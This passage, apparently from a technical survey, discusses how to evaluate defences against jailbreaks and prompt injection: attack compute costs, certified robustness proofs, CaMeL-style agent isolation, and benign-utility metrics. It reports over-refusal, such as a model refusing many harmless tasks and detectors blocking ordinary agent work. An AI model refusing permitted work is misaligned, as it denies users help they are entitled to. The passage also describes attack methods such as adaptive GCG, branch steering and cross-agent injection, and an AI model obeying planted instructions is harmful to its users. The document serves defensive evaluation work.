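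Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on training. On axes with both amounts in factors of ten, the relationship is roughly a line, which corresponds to:

A = c · D<sup>s</sup>

A is the attack computation needed, D is the computation used for adversarial training, c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling D would double A. The slope was below 1 at every model size tested. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more often than before.

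Larger models may eventually reverse the attacker's advantage. Their lines lie higher and further left, so attacking them takes more compute even after less adversarial training. If the shift continued, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model would take more compute than defending it. But the trend comes from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and mostly from one kind of training. The defender might gain the advantage sooner with a more efficient method than GCG for generating the training examples.

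Changing the attack favours the attacker. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack text from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of the robustness they had learned on spam. No model size held up well when the text went at the beginning. The doubling comparison also leaves out that a defender trains the model once, while GCG needs a new search for each text. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker uses less compute in total.

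### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the compute used by jailbreaks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a neural network carries out. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient takes about another 4NL.

They applied this count to three attacks. Each attempt with a template, which puts the request into a randomly chosen known disguise, costs one reply from the target and one verdict from a judge model. PAIR adds the cost of running the model that rewrites the prompt. A GCG step also includes 128 candidate suffixes and a gradient calculation, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more runs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, that part comes to:

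(128 + 3) × 2 × 7,000,000,000 × 100 ≈ 183 trillion operations, or 183 TFLOPs

Generating a 250-token reply takes 3.5 TFLOPs. Many tests limit both attacks to ten "queries", which allows GCG far more computation than the other attack.

The main measure is the compute to 50% risk, which is the average number of operations used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated it for 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, allowing up to ten steps.

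| Model | GCG (TFLOPs) | PAIR (TFLOPs) | Templates (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Against Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient attack (GCG) used about 17 times as much compute as templates and succeeded in 73% of cases after ten steps, compared with 94% for templates. But 400 TFLOPs covers only about two GCG steps on this model, and the standard attack runs for 500. A full run may still succeed against a model on which GCG failed to reach 50% here.

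GCG used twenty times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest has about 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much compute. The larger model's extra resistance accounts for only a small part of the increase.

The compute used for judging adds to the uncertainty. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens for each verdict, which takes 32 TFLOPs by the formula. That is more than the 8.2 TFLOPs reported in total for breaking the smallest model with templates, so the lengths used in the calculation must differ from the stated averages. A judge that used more compute would narrow the gap between 400 and 23, although GCG would still take several times as much compute. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer doesn't need a judge, and so avoids this compute.

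Plotting attacks on the same axis also makes it easier to see which one needs the least compute. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Templates still needed the least compute to reach a 50% success rate, and the amount rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, so the training would barely hinder an attacker free to choose between attacks. The compute needed also varied by up to five times between kinds of harm on the same model, so an average may be a poor guide to the harm a developer most wants to prevent.

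### Possible attacks and affordable ones

Researchers disagree about how much these costs should matter. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of ordinary computing power could break a defence at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues are more interested in whether breaking it costs the attacker more than the result is worth.

The best argument for testing what is possible is that only the first attacker has to do the search, since others can copy the result. As Anthropic points out, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. The effort measured in a test is also only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better method may need less. Someone who tested Qwen2.5-7B only with GCG would have overestimated the effort needed for a jailbreak many times over. Small budgets can make defences look stronger than they are if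 they slow a search down without removing the weakness, as many image defences did by disrupting gradients.

Supporters of measuring the effort an attack takes can point to cryptography, where engineers judge a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Trying every key will eventually break an ordinary cipher, but this doesn't matter if it would take longer than the age of the universe. Tests of language models need a limit too, because a model that samples its words gives almost any reply a tiny chance of appearing, so unlimited attempts would break nearly every defence. "Commodity computing" is itself a budget, though a generous one. Criminals who steal small sums will give up if each theft costs more than it brings in, even if a well-funded laboratory could still break the defence.

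The comparison with ciphers is less reassuring in dollar terms. Running GCG for up to ten steps on all 200 requests took Ehghaghi and colleagues 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or one to three minutes per request. Templates took less than 20 seconds per request. If a GPU rents for two dollars an hour, the most expensive of these attacks costs about ten cents per request. At such low prices, a seventeenfold difference in cost would not deter an attacker, and these models fail by either standard.

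Counting operations also leaves out factors that may matter more in practice, such as the attacker's working time, the price of queries to a hosted model and the risk that the provider closes the account. Outsiders often can't calculate the number of operations for commercial models, because developers seldom publish the number of parameters.

A claim that safeguards prevent users from obtaining instructions for a weapon calls for the stricter test, because one determined attacker may be enough and the working prompt can spread. A paper's claim that a new defence is robust also calls for the stricter test. Cost is a better standard for bulk fraud and other crimes with small returns, and for claims that a filter makes attacks several times as expensive. In those cases the relevant figure is the cost per victim, allowing for reuse of the same text.

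### Comparing only at matched budgets

Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same budget in the same unit. Opus 4.6's 78.6% after 200 attempts and Fable 5.1's 1.0% after fifteen don't measure progress between the models, because the budgets, attacks and tasks all differ.

Attack success rates after the same number of attempts are comparable only if the test and its scoring are also the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic also corrected grading errors in the older Gray Swan benchmark and reported a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 on indirect injections after 100 attempts, down from the 63% published earlier.

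Comparing models also requires an equally strong attacker. In February, Shade failed in every coding scenario against Opus 4.6 with 200 attempts. In September, with the same number of attempts, it succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, so these figures can't establish that the newer model is weaker. Establishing that would require running the same version of Shade on both models.

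To compare defences fairly, testers should attack each one, and the undefended model, on the same cases with the same budget, and let the attacker adapt to each defence. The budget's unit matters if a defence runs the model five times per message. With 100 queries against each system, an attacker who has to run everything locally would need about five times as much computation against that defence, while an attacker using a hosted service would pay for 100 messages either way.

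If one defence's curve lies below the other's at every budget, the ranking is clear. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how persistent an attacker the developer expects. In the computer-use test without extended thinking or safeguards, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Sonnet 4.5 than against Opus 4.6 at one attempt (19.0% against 20.0%), but more often at 200 (92.9% against 85.7%). The test had only 14 goals, so the difference at 200 attempts is a single goal, and testers would need many more goals to establish that the curves cross.

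## When robustness can be proved

However large the attack budget, a failed attack cannot rule out a better one, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof gives a lower bound. If someone can show that a classifier labels every permitted version of a review correctly, no attacker who keeps to the permitted changes can flip that label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. It may be too low, because a classifier can be robust on an input even when the proof fails. The truth therefore lies between two measurable numbers:

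certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Jia and colleagues measured both for film-review classifiers, using 1,000 IMDB reviews in which the attacker could swap any number of words for similar ones. They ran a genetic attack to get the upper bound. This attack repeatedly changes and combines a population of altered texts. The table shows their results for a small neural network, a CNN, trained in three ways.

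| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered copies of each review | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To make the proof succeed | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The third network's robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The second network's could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, and the experiment can't show whether that range is wide because the attack was too weak or because the proven lower bound was too low.

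### Carrying ranges through the network

Jia and colleagues proved these results with interval bound propagation, which they adapted from image classifiers. A network turns each word into a list of numbers, its word vector, and passes these through layers of arithmetic to compute a final score. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the vector with a range wide enough to cover every word the attacker could use in that position.

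In an invented example, the attacker may use "best", "finest" or "better", whose vectors are (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1). The first number ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose the score is twice the first number minus three times the second, and a score above zero means a positive review. The lowest score these ranges allow uses the smallest first number and the largest second number, giving 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. The highest is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. In a real network, these ranges would feed into the next layer, and so on through the last layer. If the worst final score still gives the correct label, the input is certified.

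This example gets no certificate, because the range includes negative scores. But the three words actually score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so no permitted swap changes the label. The score of −0.2 comes from the vector (0.5, 0.4), which belongs to none of the words. Ranges don't record which numbers occur together, and the extra width this adds can grow from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues reduced the slack by training the network to minimise a combination of two losses:

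(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

During training, the weight κ rose gradually while the ranges widened from single points to their full size. The network also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that the ranges fitted them more closely. Without this rearrangement, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews used for tuning. The training reduced benign accuracy somewhat. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

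### Voting over random replacements

Interval bound propagation has to follow the calculation inside the network, and Jia and colleagues' version needs whole-word vectors, which BERT doesn't use. *SAFER* avoids both requirements with randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs. The defence replaces each word in a review with one drawn at random from a set of related words, and classifies the result. It does this many times and returns the most common label.

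The proof relies on similar words having similar replacement sets. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and the sets for these two words have 95 of their 100 members in common. The swap can then change any label's share of the vote by at most 5 percentage points. If the attacker makes R swaps and the sets overlap by fractions q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>R</sub>, the limit is:

largest change in vote share = 1 − q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>R</sub>

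With three swaps and 95% overlaps, this comes to 14.3 points. The attacker might move that much of the vote from the leading label to the runner-up, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 28.5 points. A vote of 70% to 30% has a large enough lead, but 60% to 40% doesn't.

Ten such swaps would require a lead of more than 80 points, and *SAFER* lets the attacker swap every word in the review. Certificates are still possible because many swaps have no effect on the vote. *SAFER* groups words that are linked by chains of synonyms. If a group is small enough, all its words have the same replacement set, so swapping one for another does not change the vote.

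The maximum size of the replacement set, K, is a setting of the defence. It doesn't affect which synonyms the attacker may use. *SAFER* reports these results for a CNN on IMDB reviews:

| K | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

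A larger K makes the vote harder to change but replaces words with less closely related ones, so less of the original review reaches the classifier. Raising K from 20 to 100 added more than 15 points of certified accuracy and lowered benign accuracy by less than half a point. At 1,000, the proof covers nearly all the reviews that the classifier gets right, but the classifier gets far fewer right. Choosing K for the smallest gap between benign and certified accuracy would therefore select the worst classifier in the table.

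The same method gave BERT a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while ordinary BERT scored 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. On a set of Amazon texts, however, the CNN's certified accuracy was only 24.92%. Because the certificates depend on a sample of votes, each also has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester can set at 1%, for example. They cover only swaps from a particular synonym table, not typing errors or added words. Jia and colleagues' method scored 79.74% with *SAFER*'s table and 74.2% with their own, so certified accuracies are comparable only when the attacker's permitted changes are the same.

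### Certificates for large language models

The two methods date from 2019 and 2020, and certificates for large language models remain much weaker. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for both bounds. They attacked defended chat models with a variant of GCG, the suffix search described earlier, that optimised the text against the whole defended system. Defences that treat a given prompt the same way every time, such as perplexity filters and safety reminders, had 0% to 2% robustness. Defences that alter the prompt at random still seemed to hold in 62% to 88% of cases.

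Chen and colleagues don't trust the second result. A 20-token suffix should be able to change a detector's verdict, so they think the randomness kept the search from finding attacks that work. A proof doesn't depend on such a search, so they used randomised smoothing to prove a lower bound on the robustness of detectors of harmful requests. The proof covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request for a detector built on GPT-4o, and an average of 6.41 for one built on Llama-3-8B when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both averages are well below the 20 suffix tokens that an attacker using GCG normally controls.

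Better mathematics could raise these numbers, but there is a limit. A detector certified to flag a ten-token request after any ten substitutions would have to flag every ten-token text, including harmless ones. But an attacker can reword a request so that almost every token changes and the harmful goal stays the same. The earlier proofs used synonym tables to define a set of texts with the same correct label, but nobody has a usable definition of such a set for jailbreaks, where any text is allowed.

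Some certificates deal with this by assuming something about the attack. SmoothLLM sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The original proof of its robustness assumed that an adversarial suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and found that attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a given probability. In their example, changing six characters of a GCG suffix leaves at most a 5% chance of success, and ten altered copies are enough for a calculated 95% chance that the defence works.

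The 5% comes from measuring known attacks, so the calculation may not hold for a new attack that tolerates altered characters better. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random copies. Their result is useful for choosing settings against a familiar attack, but it isn't a lower bound for every attack.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to avoid defining a set of texts. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers, drew boxes around the resulting internal representations, and checked whether the final layer would flag every point inside. In all three classifiers, the final layer failed to flag some points. The missed points are not necessarily jailbreaks, because a box can include points that no text produces, just as the ranges did in the film-review example. Even a successful proof would have left out some harmful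 texts. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts that had not been used to draw it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A different kind of guarantee doesn't require the model to recognise attacks. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits the actions that planted instructions can cause. Like the output filter that withstood the tests by Deep and colleagues, it relies on ordinary program code outside the model.

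Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. One language model, the planner, receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

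If the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's files, the second model may write something odd in response, but it can't delete anything, and the program contains no deletion step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new action.

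A permitted action can still do harm if an attacker controls the data passed to it. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the email. CaMeL's security policies are meant to stop this, for example by blocking private data from going to anyone not authorised to read it. CaMeL doesn't try to stop planted text from making a summary misleading. Its guarantee therefore limits unauthorised actions but doesn't set a lower bound on how often the agent does the user's task correctly under attack.

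The guarantee also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text, and on the interpreter tracking data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a case where the tracking fails. A program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance.

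Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs for its data tracking. Attacks on its agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the agent benchmark used in earlier tests. Programs can declare exceptions to the tracking rules, so the proofs do not guarantee that every attack will fail.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites a published result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. The table shows the share of that version's 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed without any attack. "Linked CaMeL" is their extension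 of CaMeL that also protects messages between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Linked CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most failures occurred because such an agent cannot add a step in response to what it reads. Stronger models write better plans and their completion rates fall less, although Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

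These tests had the security policies switched off, so they probably understate how much full protection reduces task completion. Garby and colleagues found that switching the policies on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed.

Protecting each agent separately also left a gap. In one task, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, including an instruction planted on the website, and sent a malicious link. Such attacks succeeded in 0.5% of benchmark cases with GPT-4.1, compared with 36.1% without CaMeL. Linked CaMeL sends untrusted text separately from instructions, so the next planner never reads it, and no attack succeeded. As with other fixed injections, that result is weak evidence by itself, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even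 without protection, so the argument for the design rests on what the interpreter blocks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way, because a plan has to cover whatever might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. If a plan includes closing any cookie notice, for example, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it without containing any instruction.

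Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, report that branch steering attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the basic two-model design, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (94.4%). Their defence, COBRA, fixes in advance which websites, tools and values each branch may use. It blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of the basic design's performance on ordinary tasks. They assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works but cannot see the plan for a particular task or adapt to it.

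## Measuring accuracy on benign inputs

CaMeL's cost to users shows up as unfinished tasks, but other defences cause different problems. A retrained model may give worse answers, and a filter may block a harmless question. What to measure depends on what the defence changes:

| What the defence does | What to measure without an attack |
|---|---|
| Changes a text classifier | Share of texts labelled correctly |
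| Changes a chat model's prompt or weights | Scores on tasks with known answers, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Adds a detector | False positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags |
| Protects an agent | Share of the user's tasks completed (also measured during an attack) |
| Any of these | Added delay and computing cost |

Each benign accuracy figure should be compared with that of the same system without the defence. A defended agent that completes 60% of its tasks has lost a third of its ability if it completed 90% without the defence, and none if it completed 60%.

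### Win rates and absolute scores

When a request to a chat model has no single right answer, evaluators often use the win rate as a shortcut. The defended model and a reference model answer the same prompts, and a strong language model picks the better reply to each. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the defended model's reply.

StruQ and SecAlign both train a model to ignore instructions planted in data. Both papers used this measure, with davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. The defended models beat davinci003 about as often as undefended ones did, so both papers concluded that the training had preserved the models' usefulness.

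Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, dispute this. (They are a different team from the Jia and colleagues who certified film-review classifiers.) Suppose an undefended model answers 90% of questions correctly and the defended version 75%, but the reference model is so poor that the judge prefers either one's reply 95% of the time. Both then have a win rate of 95%, which hides the 15-point loss. They recommend also measuring absolute utility:

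absolute utility = average over (p, r) of U(f(p), r)

Here p is a prompt, r is its known correct response and f(p) is the model's response. U is a score suited to the task. For a multiple-choice question it is 1 or 0, and for a summary it can measure how many words the response shares with a reference summary.

When Jia and colleagues retested the two defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they used the undefended version of that model as the reference, so a defended model of equal quality would have won about half the comparisons. StruQ won 21.6% and SecAlign won 36.4%.

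They also measured absolute scores on 700 prompts from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and on 200 multiple-choice exam questions. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the language tasks and the second is for the exam questions. The attack columns give the model's score on the attacker's task, so a lower score is safer.

| Model | Score without attack | Fixed attack | GCG adapted to the defence |
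|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.65; 0.45 | 0.52; 0.46 | 1.00; 1.00 |
| The same with StruQ | 0.54; 0.35 | 0.03; 0.10 | 1.00; 1.00 |
| The same with SecAlign | 0.48; 0.34 | 0.06; 0.14 | 0.46; 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71; 0.73 | 0.68; 0.75 | Not tested |

The exam questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. A fall from 0.45 to 0.35 therefore removes half of the model's advantage over guessing. SecAlign won more comparisons than StruQ but scored lower on the language tasks, so the win rate alone would have been a misleading way to choose between them.

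A well-matched reference model doesn't fully solve the problem. Jia and colleagues also tested versions of StruQ and SecAlign built from Llama-3-8B before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Against an undefended counterpart, StruQ won 48% of comparisons and SecAlign 55%, which suggests no loss, but their absolute scores were 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Differences this small could partly be due to chance, though all four went in the same direction. The loss was much smaller than on the other model, so these results leave open whether such training has to reduce ability.

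The defences were also less effective than their developers reported. The original tests mostly used one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase, and GCG scored 0.04 or lower against the defences. With varied tasks, ordinary GCG scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Both defences strip their own special markers from incoming data, so the adapted attack used the ordinary tokens most similar to those markers. The GCG tests covered only 50 language-task cases and 25 exam questions, but StruQ clearly failed, since it made the model less capable and gave no protection against the adapted attack. SecAlign gave some protection against that attack.

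OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini with Instruction Hierarchy, which teaches a model to put the developer's instructions above text from tools or web pages. The model scored well on benign prompts, but under a fixed attack it did the attacker's tasks about as well as it normally did the user's. Jia and colleagues conclude that the model stayed useful, which is plausible, but they had no undefended version of it for comparison.

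### Why a good ranking is not enough

Developers often summarise a detector's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless text.

Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose detector A scores 92% of attacks above every harmless text and the other 8% below them all. Detector B scores 8% of harmless texts above every attack and the other 92% below them all. Both have an AUC of 0.92. Detector A can catch 92% of attacks without any false alarms, while B cannot catch any attack without flagging at least 8% of harmless texts.

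Jia and colleagues found problems of this kind in two published detectors. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks and caught every injection in the fixed attack, but it also flagged 89% of the clean data, and 84% on the exam questions.

Attention Tracker, which checks whether a model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to the injected one, had an AUC of 1.00 on both sets and no false positives, yet it missed 69% of the injections in the exam questions. A different threshold would have separated injected from clean inputs almost perfectly, but finding it would have required labelled examples of those attacks. Testers should therefore fix the threshold before the test and report both error rates at that threshold.

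Attention Tracker's good ranking also did not hold against an adaptive attacker. Jia and colleagues attacked it using GCG with a joint objective for the detector and the model. When the search could rewrite both the injected instruction and the text before it, the detector missed 96% of attacks on the language tasks and all of those on the exam questions.

### False alarms in an agent's work

A detector that protects an agent mostly reads tool outputs, such as database records and confirmation messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often fifteen detectors flag harmless outputs of this kind. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no language model and no attack, which produced 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs.

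| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| PromptGuard, first version | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The last column comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One of PIGuard's false alarms was a message confirming a password change, which it gave the highest possible score.

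False alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of outputs because each task has several outputs and one false alarm blocks the task. With three or four outputs per task, even ProtectAI v1, with its 3.5% false-alarm rate, blocks about one task in eight.

A false positive rate applies only to the kind of text used to measure it. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it only on those would not have revealed its problems with tool outputs. The first PromptGuard flagged 89% of the clean data in the language tasks that Jia and colleagues used, but only 4.8% of τ-bench outputs.

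Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but it may also let most attacks through. When Liu set PIGuard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, the detector caught only 2.1% of the injected ones. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% at the same false positive rate. Both figures are for fixed attacks.

Running the whole agent shows how much these false alarms affect the user. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks when it was not under attack, and adding PIGuard cut this to 54.4%. Nasr and colleagues found the same 35-point drop with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard stopped a fixed attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time without it, but *AutoDojo*'s own attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

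### Finishing the task during an attack

Testers should also measure utility under attack, which is how often the agent completes the user's task when an injection is present. This is separate from attack success, because an agent can carry out the planted instruction and then finish the user's task, or do neither.

Suppose a filter stops the whole task whenever it flags a tool output. If it catches every injection, the attack success rate is zero, but so is utility under attack. Anyone who can plant a suspicious sentence can stop the agent from working, which is what some attackers want. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, note that AgentDojo includes denial-of-service attacks, which count as successful when the agent fails to complete the user's task. A filter that removes only the flagged text may allow the agent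 to continue, but the agent will fail if it needed something else in that text.

### Delay and computing cost

A defence can leave every answer unchanged and still make a system too slow. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, measure added delay as a fraction of the undefended system's response time:

added delay = (T<sub>defended</sub> − T<sub>undefended</sub>) / T<sub>undefended</sub>

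In tests from the paper that introduced the jailbreak defence DoubtProbe, SmoothLLM, which sends the model several altered copies of each prompt, added a delay of 13.07 times the normal response time, so a response took about 14 times as long. DoubtProbe added only 5%. It has a language model break the request into parts, reconstruct it from those parts and check whether anything important got lost, while a separate check looks for harmful intent. These checks run while the main model writes its reply, which the system holds back until they finish.

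Running the checks in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce computation, so testers need to report both. Yin and colleagues timed only five harmless and five harmful prompts. That is enough to show that SmoothLLM is slow, but not to rank defences whose delays differ by a few per cent.

For agents, testers can measure the time per completed task, which includes any extra steps the defence causes. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), the agent averaged 3.97 seconds per AgentDojo task without an attack or a defence. With defences, it averaged 5.76 seconds for Progent (which checks tool calls against rules), 6.02 for the paper's own defence and 11.68 for Drift.

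### Choosing the harmless requests

Ordinary tasks, such as maths problems and coding exercises, show whether a model has kept its abilities. They are a poor test of whether it wrongly refuses requests, because few of them contain anything that a safety measure might mistake for an attack. XSTest, a small set, and the larger OR-Bench test this with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

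*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in a blank reply instead of adding one word at a time. Two of the defences change only the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to be safe, and RPO adds an optimised safety instruction.

| Defence | Refusals, ordinary tasks | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 12.22% |
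| Self-Reminder | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO | 0.19% | 28.33% |

On science, maths and coding questions, both defences refused less than 1% of the time, and RPO looked slightly better. On XSTest, Self-Reminder raised refusals by 8.34 percentage points and RPO by 16.11. Hazimeh and colleagues used 180 prompts from each set, so these increases amount to about 15 and 29 extra refusals. The exact sizes are uncertain, but testing only on ordinary tasks would have missed the extra refusals and wrongly favoured RPO.

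Detectors make similar mistakes. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections, and 48% of harmless prompts they had written to resemble attacks. Even a request for help writing instructions that resist attacks can look suspicious, because it uses the same vocabulary as an attack.

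They then added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. The false positive rate on the prompts they had written fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. The detector had learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt, so a test set in that style would have hidden the remaining false positives. Testers therefore need some harmless prompts from a source that the defence's developers did not use.

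Refusal rates on deliberately difficult prompts are not estimates of the rate in everyday use. If 2% of a product's traffic resembled the public security prompts and the rest were ordinary, Shire and Kim's detector would flag about 1.8% of all requests. A company selling the product to security engineers might see a rate much closer to 31%.

Testing on benign requests that look harmful can't replace testing on ordinary ones either. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 led to refusals of 10.3% of ordinary instructions but only 0.4% of the harmful-looking prompts in OR-Bench. Goal Prioritization led to refusals of 2.4% of ordinary instructions and 8.3% of OR-Bench prompts.

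Real traffic has the right mix of requests, and Anthropic has used it to measure refusals by its Constitutional Classifiers. But real traffic is unlabelled, and some of the flagged requests will be real attacks, so someone has to review a sample before calling them false positives. Privacy rules may limit that review, and a new product has no traffic to sample.

### Different wordings of the same request

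A model may answer a harmless question but refuse a paraphrase of it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* using ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 prompts. They built it by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the collection. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed them. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's, a difference that the overall refusal rate doesn't show.

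The measure is rough. Another team might have chosen a different threshold or weights, and the similarity check was loose enough that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A simpler test is to count the requests that a model accepts in every wording. If a model refused each of six wordings independently 5% of the time, it would refuse at least one wording of 26% of requests. Benign tests usually try only one wording per request, so they would show only the 5% refusal rate.

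### When attacks are rare

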